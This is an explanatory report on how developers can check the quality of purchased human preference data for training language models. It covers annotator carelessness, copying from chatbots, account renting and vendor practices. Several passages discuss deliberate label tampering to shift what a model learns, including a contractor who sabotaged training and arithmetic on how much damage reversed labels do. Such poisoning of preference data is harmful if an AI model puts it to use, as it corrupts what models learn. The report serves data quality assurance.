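# How buyers of human feedback data can verify its quality

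## What does a buyer of human feedback get, and why is its quality hard to see?

Human feedback data are records of people's judgments about the output of AI models. The usual unit is the comparison, which consists of a prompt, two AI-generated answers to it, and one person's choice of the better answer. Developers train a language model on comparisons after it has learned to continue text and before they release it to the public. They ask people for these judgments because it is much harder to write a program that checks whether an explanation is clear or a story is good than one that checks a sum or runs code.

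Developers usually get human feedback through a vendor, a company that recruits annotators and sells their judgments. The annotators, who make the choices, are typically the vendor's contractors. The buyer is the developer, which pays for the data and trains on it. According to Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, Claude models generate several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers also publish a "system card" with each new model. The card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists "data-labeling services and paid contractors" among the sources of training data. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted on the website ConductAtlas, mentions "data work platforms" whose workers do "preference selection".

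### One comparison, from prompt to model

Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, describes collecting these data as one of the most opaque parts of the process. The best public view comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which releases the HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to follow a single comparison from start to finish.

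The prompt came from a real conversation between a user and a chatbot in one of two public collections. Two different models from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The vendor Scale AI found and managed the annotators for general, science and programming questions, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, programming annotators had to have worked as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent. Three to five people judged each item independently. Each chose a point on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, or marked that neither answer was valid, and then justified the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

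The team then dropped every item that even one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining item, it averaged the three labels closest to one another, or discarded the item if those three were more than two points apart. This left 40,476 comparisons, from a workforce of over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang and colleagues also mention a training course, trial assignments that annotators had to pass, automated checks, and reviewers who went over finished work by hand.

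The human feedback business is rushed. Lambert describes a smaller contract as worth about $500,000 and lasting six weeks. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers a batch every week, and both expect to throw away much of the early batches.

What the buyer does next is train a reward model, a model that predicts which answer people prefer. It gives every answer a score, r. Under the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

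P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, and a surprising choice moves them more than an expected one. If A leads by two points, a label for A pushes the scores apart in proportion to 0.12, while a label for B pushes them together in proportion to 0.88, about seven times as strongly. The push is the same size whether the label for B came from an expert who spotted a hidden mistake in A or from somebody who clicked at random.

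The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the main model toward answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can leave out the reward model. Its method adjusts the main model directly, making the preferred answer in each comparison more probable relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. This method is simpler, but it uses the same comparisons, so it doesn't address a buyer's concerns about their quality.

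### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when a customer can judge their quality. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a customer can inspect before buying, from experience qualities, which the customer discovers only afterwards. His 1974 paper *Advertising as Information* gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the customer cannot judge with confidence even after using them. Car repair is the standard example. When the car runs again, the customer knows that the repair was sufficient but still cannot tell whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

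*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) separates two meanings that the term has since acquired. In the first, the customer is like the motorist, who does not know what the car needs but notices whether the problem has gone away. In the second, the customer knows what to ask for but cannot observe whether the seller supplied it, as with organic vegetables or tuna from boats that spare dolphins. The customer finds out how the tuna tastes by eating it, but never finds out how it was caught.

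Most of the price of a specialist's label pays for who judged and how. The buyer orders judgments from people with a certain qualification who read both answers with care and decide without help from a chatbot. Whether that happened is hard to verify from the delivered data. Other parts of the delivery are easier to judge. The buyer can count the items and look for blank fields on the day they arrive, and it may find out later whether the model got better.

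### What can be wrong with a label

A label is defective unless the promised kind of person made the choice with the promised care. A defective label may still look right, and often it will be right. A label can be defective in five main ways.

- The annotator is careless: tired, bored or in a hurry. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model carelessness as a coin flip, which means that where one answer is clearly better, a careless label is still correct half the time.
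- The annotator copies the choice from an AI. The choice may be quite sensible, but the buyer has paid for a human and received something it could have generated itself, along with the other model's biases. GPT-4, for example, is known to favor its own answers when it acts as the judge, as Wang and colleagues note.
- The annotator is not qualified. A person without the chemistry or the Korean may read both answers attentively and still have little to go on except how confident they sound.
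- The annotator uses a shortcut, perhaps without noticing. Lambert lists length, formatting, the opening words and flattery as features that sway people. A toy example in the lecture slides by Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, has the bare answer "Paris" losing to a version with a date and a landmark attached.
- Somebody tampers, meaning that they falsify labels deliberately in order to change what the model learns. Liu and colleagues assume no bad intent in their own model, but they cite theoretical work on annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the result toward their own interests.

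All of these except tampering can produce preference noise, the general term for labels that differ from what careful annotators would choose when nobody planned the errors. Random choices dilute the data, and a buyer can partly make up for them by buying more. A preference for long answers is a consistent bias, so more data from the same annotators only reinforces it in the model. Tampering also pushes labels in a consistent direction, and the person doing it can choose a narrow target and leave all other labels alone.

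### Three obstacles to inspection

Even careful annotators disagree. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared model outputs against explicit written criteria, and the team still removed 15% of the samples because the annotators reached no consensus. So an inspector who finds an odd label cannot conclude that it is a mistake, as Liu and colleagues stress.

In their model, if 70% of careful people would choose answer A on an item and a careful expert judges it again, a fully careful annotator will agree with the expert 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An annotator who flips a coin on one item in five will agree 56.4% of the time, so the inspector has to detect a gap of 1.6 percentage points. On an item where 95% of careful people would choose A, the two rates are 90.5% and 82.4%, and the gap of 8.1 points is far easier to detect. Inspection therefore works worst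 on matters of taste and judgment, which are a large part of why developers pay for human opinions.

Pooling makes quality even harder to see. A developer mixes each annotator's labels with those of many others, often from several vendors, and frequently adds AI-generated data. If the finished model performs poorly, the developer can't tell from the model which supplier was responsible. Even before the data is mixed, it can be hard to tell why vendors' labels differ. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts, while Translated's more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, but also that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. They could not determine which explanation was right because the two vendors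 had worked on different kinds of prompt. Sending the same few hundred prompts to both would have helped.

The last obstacle is that the buyer receives the annotator's choice but not a record of the process it paid for. One choice among seven options carries less than three bits of information, and it doesn't show whether the annotator had a degree, spent ten minutes reading or used a chatbot. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with folk advice that motorists should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, as evidence that the mechanic replaced something. The closest equivalent in HelpSteer3 is the written justification, but a chatbot can write one in seconds. A vendor may have better evidence, such as how long the annotator had the item open, but the buyer sees it only if the vendor shares it.

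### Can the buyer not simply test the data?

A developer is much better equipped to check what it buys than a motorist is. Its own staff can judge answers, so they can relabel a sample of each batch. It can also train a test model on the batch and see whether the model improves. If these checks work, calling feedback a credence good is an exaggeration, because it is closer to canned tuna, which buyers can judge once they eat it, than to car repair.

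Buyers do reject early batches, and Lambert describes the hope that the new data will visibly improve the model by week four or five. But by then, the vendor on a six-week contract has delivered most of the batches. The result is also hard to interpret, because a team new to human feedback may see no improvement when its own training setup is not ready. Lambert describes such teams having to keep collecting data through the final weeks anyway. Liu and colleagues call the trained model's performance an aggregate, delayed and noisy proxy for any one annotator's effort.

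A quicker test is to train only a reward model and measure how well it predicts comparisons that the developer held back. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since a reward model that predicts choices well may not produce a better main model. The test also won't reveal a bias that the annotators share if the held-back comparisons come from the same people. A shared bias toward long answers, for example, will raise the score, because the reward model will have learned to predict it.

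Relabeling tests annotators more directly, but it requires checking many labels. Liu and colleagues calculated how many an inspector must check to tell fully careful annotators from partly careless ones with a tolerable error rate. They assumed that the inspector knows what share of people would prefer each answer, which makes the problem unrealistically easy. Even so, on three of four public datasets the inspector would need to check between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, which is a tenth to a half of a week's output for someone who produces 1,000 labels a week. The fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear-cut, required far fewer. They point out that a buyer who can afford that much expert time could have the experts do the labeling instead, but would then need a way to check the experts.

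A large, thinly spread workforce poses a different problem, because each annotator produces few labels. HelpSteer3 has three to five labels for each of its 40,476 comparisons, which works out at roughly 19 to 32 labels per annotator, or somewhat more if one includes the items that the filters removed. A buyer therefore can't inspect 100 labels from the average annotator. It can still pool its checks to learn something about a whole batch or a vendor at a reasonable cost, but it will learn much less about any individual. Relabeling also reveals almost nothing about whether a sensible choice came from a chemist or a chatbot. Feedback is therefore only partly a credence good, and how much so depends on how much the buyer will spend on checking and whether it can check how the labels were produced as well as the labels themselves.

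## What is known about how labeling vendors work?

Vendors disclose little about how they produce labels. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked documents, anonymous workers, undercover reporting and, since October 2026, a set of legal complaints. This evidence is enough to show that people have submitted worthless or AI-written work. There is much weaker evidence about how often they do so, and weaker still about how much of that work reaches the buyer.

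### The trade in 2026

Mercor started in 2023 as a recruiting tool and now supplies lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge AI answers. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in November in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation. According to a Chinese summary of a July report by the technology news site The Information, written by 茄子 (2026) and titled *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build general-purpose AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

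Several large vendors compete for labeling work. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates and now earns nearly $1 billion a year from AI training, Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. Sacra's investor research, *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, has estimates for five more vendors.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Source |
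|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion a year | pace in June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Scale AI | $1.5 billion a year | apparently around Meta's 2025 investment | Sacra |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Sacra |
| Handshake | nearly $1 billion a year | 2026 | Hornstein and Weinberg |
| Turing | $300 million | 2024 | Sacra |
| micro1 | $300 million a year | pace in April 2026 | Sacra |
| Invisible | $134 million | 2024 | Sacra |

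These add up to about $6.4 billion a year. The total is crude because the figures come from different years and include work other than comparisons, such as writing prompts and test questions. According to Sacra, eight customers, all AI labs or large cloud companies, account for most of the spending, so a typical buyer is big enough to make demands of its vendors.

Most of the experts in Mercor's network must be doing very little work, or none. Foody writes of more than five million of them "getting paid" to train AI, but two-thirds of Mercor's first-half revenue is about $410 million, or about $80 per expert over six months. A buyer therefore can't tell from the size or quality of a vendor's network who worked on its own batch.

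### Between the buyer and the annotator

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media used internal documents to describe Project Lily, a large feedback operation at OpenAI (Cox, 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'*). According to the article, hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts. For each prompt, a contractor summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of answers.

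Mercor supplies some of the contractors who review ChatGPT material for OpenAI, and other contractors check their work. Scale AI recruits freelancers through platforms it owns, chiefly Remotasks and Outlier. Outlier alone has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. A freelancer may then pass the work on to someone else, as the trade in freelancer accounts shows.

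Each extra layer between the buyer and the annotators makes it harder for the buyer to know what the annotators are doing, even when nobody cheats. Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet that Surge AI had given to gig workers who were fine-tuning Anthropic's models. It listed websites to use as sources, including Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and websites to avoid, including the *New York Times* and Reddit. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, Anthropic said that it had not known of the spreadsheet and that the vendor had created it without Anthropic's involvement. Surge declined to comment on this point. If the workers followed these instructions perfectly, a test of their care would have found nothing wrong, even though Anthropic would have been training on someone else's view of which sources to trust.

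### Spam in a Google project

The most detailed account of bad work concerns "Bulba Experts", a program Scale AI ran to train Google's models. *Inc.* magazine published the account in June 2025, based on internal documents and interviews, and Landymore summarizes it in Futurism's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what Scale's documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

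The program was supposed to use experts in the relevant fields. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed contributors and approved their work, told *Inc.* that customers required certain degrees but nobody verified them. The manager also said that the team assigning contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group, where they spammed every task. Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some whom Scale caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. In response, Scale issued memos calling for the rejection or removal of contributors from entire countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela, and advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

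Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before customers received anything.

Both accounts could be largely true, because *Inc.*'s documents are about what contributors submitted and Scale's reply is about what it delivered. How much spam Google received depends on how much contributors submitted and how much Scale caught, and Scale's statement gives neither figure. If a fifth of submissions were spam, and reviewers removed 90% of the spam and none of the honest work, spam would make up 2.4% of the delivered data. If reviewers caught only half the spam, it would make up 11%. The former queue manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, which is a reason to doubt the 90% catch rate, but this is one person's recollection.

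In the same month, Business Insider reported a second set of documents, 85 Scale files totaling thousands of pages that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google projects, and others listed workers whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. The lists show that Scale had a cheating problem and that it was catching people. The access settings are arguably more worrying, because strangers could edit some of the files and could in principle have altered instructions that annotators were following.

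In August 2025 TechCrunch reported, from anonymous sources, that researchers at Meta considered Scale's data poor and preferred to use its competitors Surge and Mercor. Meta disputed that there was a quality problem. This report has an advantage over the *Inc.* documents because Meta's researchers were judging data that had already passed through Scale's safeguards. Meta had also bought 49% of Scale two months earlier, so its staff had no obvious commercial reason to criticize the company. But this was an opinion about data for a different customer and year from those in the *Inc.* documents, and nobody published a measurement of the data's quality.

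Customers' decisions to leave Scale are weak evidence about the quality of its labels. In June 2025, days after Meta's investment, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google also left. OpenAI said it had already been reducing its reliance on Scale before Meta announced the deal, so Meta's stake can't be the whole explanation. But a developer can cut back on a vendor for many reasons besides bad labels. Once Meta owned nearly half of Scale, Meta's competitors also had good reason not to show Scale their training plans, even if its labels were good. Vendors' remarks about one another are also weak evidence, because they compete for customers. Scale sued Mercor in September 2025, accusing it and a former Scale employee of stealing trade secrets to win business, according to Bloomberg Government's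 *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025).

### Rented accounts

Vendors pay more in rich countries than in poor ones, which creates a market for accounts registered in rich countries. *Scams and Shadow Workers*, by AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, describes this market. Sometimes a worker in Kenya or India buys an account outright. Sometimes the account holder rents it to a "tasker", who does the work, and they split the pay. One seller claimed to have an account that paid $35 an hour. If the tasker got 40%, the share the reporters offered in one of their experiments, the tasker would make $14 an hour and the account holder $21.

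The reporters first posed as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain. "Felix", a man with a Kenyan phone number, wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. He connected through a residential proxy, a service that makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home and is harder to detect than a commercial VPN. The reporters received Outlier's confirmation by text message and stopped when the system required photo identification. Felix said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work.

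Next, Bartolome tried to buy an account from "Rehan". He paid the agreed $70 and then another $30 for a "fraud extension". Rehan demanded a further $50 and never handed over the account.

For the last experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian looking for taskers. One person from India offered to sell him an account, and six people from Kenya also responded. One of them showed a Canadian account that he said he had used the previous week, in exchange for half the pay. Another had images of project names, dates and the address of the Italian proxy he worked through. A third claimed to manage a team and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

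Outlier would not say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the people doing the work. The company said in a statement that every contributor must pass an identity check, and that it looks for fraud using "real-time behavioral signals" and other methods and investigates suspicious accounts.

The reporters never completed a false registration or obtained a working account, and one of the sellers was clearly a swindler. The claim of ten accounts a day may be sales talk. The images of recent work and the complaint about 40 blocked accounts are better evidence. A man looking for a business partner has little reason to invent a failure, and his complaint suggests that people do run accounts in bulk and that Outlier catches some of those accounts.

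According to Briefly's *AI training is booming*, Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts for AI training work. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters flagged the problem, but supposedly verified accounts remained on sale on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. The prominent vendors forbid account resale and say they have safeguards against it.

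People who rent accounts don't always make bad judgments. The tasker in Nairobi who used an Italian proxy said that he specialized in mathematical problems, and he may have been good at them. His labels would still be defective, because the buyer had paid for somebody else's work. An expert could check his mathematics and find no errors without learning where he was. His location matters most when the buyer wants to know what people in Italy prefer.

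### Contractors who use AI

A week after the Project Lily story, 404 Media published a second report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), about contractors who had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained further internal documents. According to one document, such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors.

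All three said that reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, are told not to use AI. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One contractor called AI use "the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. This contractor described needing "a little boost" and finding no joy in the job.

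The instructions to reviewers are the most useful part of the report for a buyer. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, on the grounds that these tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and machine translation. They should judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. Typical clues are repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work. The instructions also say, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." The stated reason is that contractors who know the clues can hide AI use more easily. In Slack channels where people ask for advice, many post an example and ask whether it is AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

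Mercor had hired two of the contractors. Its spokesperson said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

The report is strong evidence that contractors copy from AI and that Mercor dismisses people for it, because the documents, the sources and the company's own statement are consistent. It provides much less evidence about how well the detection works. When reviewers agree in a Slack channel that something looks like AI, they don't normally find out whether they were right. Some of the people they report may just write stiffly, and some who use AI more cleverly will pass.

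Most of the clues, such as dashes and repeated words, also concern prose, so they can't be found in a bare choice between two answers. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and writes the comment themselves would avoid almost everything on the list. Statistical comparison between annotators, which is separate from the reading these reviewers do, can detect some of this copying.

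In 2023 and 2024, Scale's supervisors were advised to use a detector on suspected spam. By 2026, the people running a comparable operation had banned detectors entirely. If they were right to do so, Scale's ZeroGPT checks probably missed some AI-written work and rejected some honest work.

### The contractor who chose the worst answer

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. The contractor said they sometimes paid no attention and chose at random, and sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. They felt guilty about doing this kind of work and weren't sure how much difference the sabotage made, because hundreds of other people were rating prompts too.

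When one answer is clearly better, choosing the wrong one deliberately does twice as much damage as choosing at random. A random choice is right half the time, so on average it doesn't push the reward model in either direction, while a deliberately wrong choice cancels out one honest label. If 5% of the labels are random, the net push toward the better answer falls by 5%, compared with 10% if they are reversed. The contractor is probably right that one person makes little difference in a large pool, particularly where several people judge each item and the buyer drops outliers, as NVIDIA's team did for HelpSteer3.

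The account is a single anonymous confession with no company or project named, and the labels can't be checked. It is still worth taking seriously because it shows that tampering requires neither special access nor a sophisticated plan. The contractor had a motive and only needed to click a button, and apparently nobody noticed.

### Pay, training and dismissal

Pay varies widely. Recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a worker in India who compared pairs of AI answers for Outlier about five hours a day for around three days and earned $20 to $30, or at most about $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid nothing. The same article quotes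 an estimate that about 34% of the time people spend working on the platform is unpaid. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

High pay does not guarantee orderly work. In June 2026, contractors training AI for Uber and Google told Business Insider about long hours, chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals (Bitter, 2026, *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*). The buyer's timetable may be partly to blame, because a vendor with weekly batches and a contract of about six weeks has to find people quickly and has little use for them once the project ends.

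Training is another weak point, and fraud detection won't help with honest workers who don't understand the task. In a survey by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This is not a reliable estimate of the share of annotators who are unqualified, because the CWA is a union with an interest in the answer, its respondents may be unusually dissatisfied, and they include people who moderate harmful content as well as people who rate answers.

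None of this testimony directly links working conditions to label quality, but the link is plausible, as the contractor who turned to AI out of boredom illustrates. Mercor's reviewers keep their reasons secret so that cheaters can't adapt, but this also prevents honest workers from correcting mistakes or contesting false accusations. If workers expect to lose their accounts at random, they have less reason to take care.

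### Monitoring and its cost

A vendor could answer many of a buyer's doubts by watching annotators more closely. Scale already collects a good deal of information about its annotators. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, with two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, the complaints object to tracking tools on workers' devices, repeated biometric identity checks by a company called Persona, and Scale's alleged failure to answer requests for personal data.

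Reuters saw noyb's five complaints against Scale AI and reported that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), DiPLab, a research group that worked with noyb, found that it could turn the resulting file into a video replaying an entire work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint draws on a recording of one worker's network traffic from May 22, 2026, which showed connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google, Fullstory and others.

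Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. A separate tool records time and screen activity on some projects, but contributors opt into it and switch it on themselves. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Awkwardly, some of these records are exactly what a buyer would want. A replay of the session would show whether an annotator scrolled through both answers or clicked after four seconds. Repeated face checks would also make account renting less attractive. Felix needed his Spanish partner only for a text message and an identity document, after which he could have worked alone. If Outlier asks for the account holder's face again at unpredictable times, the holder has to stay available.

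Some of the tracking has no such justification. A lawyer for noyb asked why LinkedIn or Facebook should know which tasks a person is working on, and it's hard to see how telling them would improve a label. A vendor could drop the advertising trackers and still record reading times, though it's unsettled whether European regulators would accept even that. If buyers ask for more evidence of how people work, annotators will probably give up some privacy and the vendor will probably take on some legal risk.

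### Is there a defect rate?

These cases can't be combined into an estimate of how common cheating is. The former queue manager mentioned 800 spammers without saying how many contributors the group had. "Tons" of people caught among thousands could mean 1% or 20%. If Felix's boast of ten accounts a day were true and every account survived, that would come to 3,650 a year, or 0.4% of Outlier's 900,000 freelancers. But he was one of an unknown number of sellers, and accounts run as a business may produce far more labels than the average account. The reported cases are also biased in both directions, because journalists look for scandals and the most skillful cheaters are never suspected.

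Vendors have better data on label quality. According to Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge*, Surge monitors accuracy on gold questions (items with a known answer, hidden among the ordinary ones), agreement between annotators, and a trust score for each worker, all in real time. These measurements could be used to estimate at least the errors that such tests can detect.

None of the vendors' replies in these cases includes a defect rate. Foody's funding announcement doesn't include one either, although a good figure would have been worth advertising. Neither Scale nor Mercor pointed to a published, audited rate when reporters asked about bad work. A buyer who wants one will probably have to require it in the contract, and will have to agree beforehand on who draws the sample and what counts as a defect.

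## How noisy is preference data, and what do developers check?

Vendors don't appear to publish defect rates, but researchers who collect comparisons usually report how often their annotators agree. Agreement is the closest thing to a public measure of label quality, but it is easy to misread. Annotators may disagree because one was careless, because they have different tastes, or because they understood the instructions differently. They may also agree because the same long, confident and wrong answer misled them all.

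### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Two people who click at random will still agree on half of all two-way choices, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators judge 100 comparisons. Each chooses the first answer 50 times, and they agree on 70 comparisons. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

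Many annotation scales have several steps, from "much better" to "much worse". Researchers measure agreement on these scales using a weighted kappa, usually with quadratic weights, so that a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha also weights disagreements by size, but it can handle more than two annotators and missing answers.

Kappa can be low even when annotators almost always agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. For *PairPref* (2026), a test of when chatbots should use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. Their raw agreement was 99.5%, but their kappa was zero because annotators accepting items at those rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. This problem is rare for comparisons shown in random order, but could easily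 arise with a yes-or-no question about whether an answer is unsafe. Buyers should therefore ask for raw agreement, kappa and how often annotators chose each option.

### How much do annotators agree?

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of comparisons for HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. If raters choose both answers equally often, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.46 and 0.26. When Wu had 50 online participants judge comparisons from HH-RLHF, their choices matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

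*TaP* (2025) reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, while AI annotators agreed with one another on more than 90% of the same comparisons. Unusually high agreement in a delivered dataset might therefore mean that the annotators were excellent or that they all used a chatbot.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, investigated whether disagreement comes from the items, the annotators or the task format. They had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 HH-RLHF comparisons, with two students per comparison. The students chose one answer or declared no preference, and at another time rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. The instructions deliberately left the meaning of "quality" vague.

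The two students gave the same verdict on 59% of comparisons, for a weighted kappa of 0.40. They chose opposite answers on 19%, and on the rest one of them had no preference. Asking for ratings instead didn't help much, since preferences inferred from the two students' ratings matched 54% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each student's choices with the same student's ratings, and these agreed only 60% of the time, about as often as the two students agreed with each other.

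Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format did not cause it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items. This is plausible, but two people are too few to show reliably whether an item is ambiguous. They will sometimes agree on a hard item by luck, which would reduce the overlap between the formats even if difficulty depended only on the items.

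People are also inconsistent when the format stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. They did so for 34 of 46 strong preferences (73.9%) and 17 of 29 slight ones (58.6%), but with so few comparisons, that gap could easily be luck. The overall rate still suggests that two different people are unlikely to agree on 95% of such items.

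### Filtering and reported agreement

The highest agreement figures come from data the developer has already filtered. For HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset NVIDIA bought from Scale AI, three to five annotators judged each comparison. The paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a raw weighted kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar labels and dropping the 10% of items with a wide spread, as NVIDIA later did for HelpSteer3, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of items whose average rounded to a tie raised it to 0.878.

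Some of this improvement is automatic. If five people choose between two answers by flipping coins, at least three of them must match, so keeping the three most similar labels always produces perfect agreement. Filtering also raises agreement on NVIDIA's six-point scale, though the effect is weaker. Wang and colleagues used this kind of filtering before calculating the kappa of 0.890 they report for HelpSteer3-Preference.

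Filtering may still be a good idea, because a reward model learns little from items on which nobody agrees, and an outlier may well be a mistake. But the filtered kappa measures agreement only among the labels that remain, so a buyer who wants to know how the annotators performed needs the unfiltered kappa.

### Taste, instructions or carelessness?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by inattention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes from disagreement caused by people's beliefs and experience. Developers should try to remove the errors but may want to preserve differences in belief, because a model for the public has to serve people who disagree.

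*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked at which kind is more common in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. Annotators split over the better answer on 24% of HelpSteer2 items and 39% of MultiPref items, excluding ties and cases where everyone's preference was slight. The researchers then read samples of the splits and recorded the likely causes, sometimes more than one per item. The table omits disagreements over refusals and safety, which were common mainly in MultiPref.

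| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual preferences, not annotator error. This conclusion is slightly stronger than their method supports. Their categories describe the prompts and answers, and none covers inattentive annotators. Two AI answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a plausible explanation for a disagreement even if one of the annotators clicked at random.

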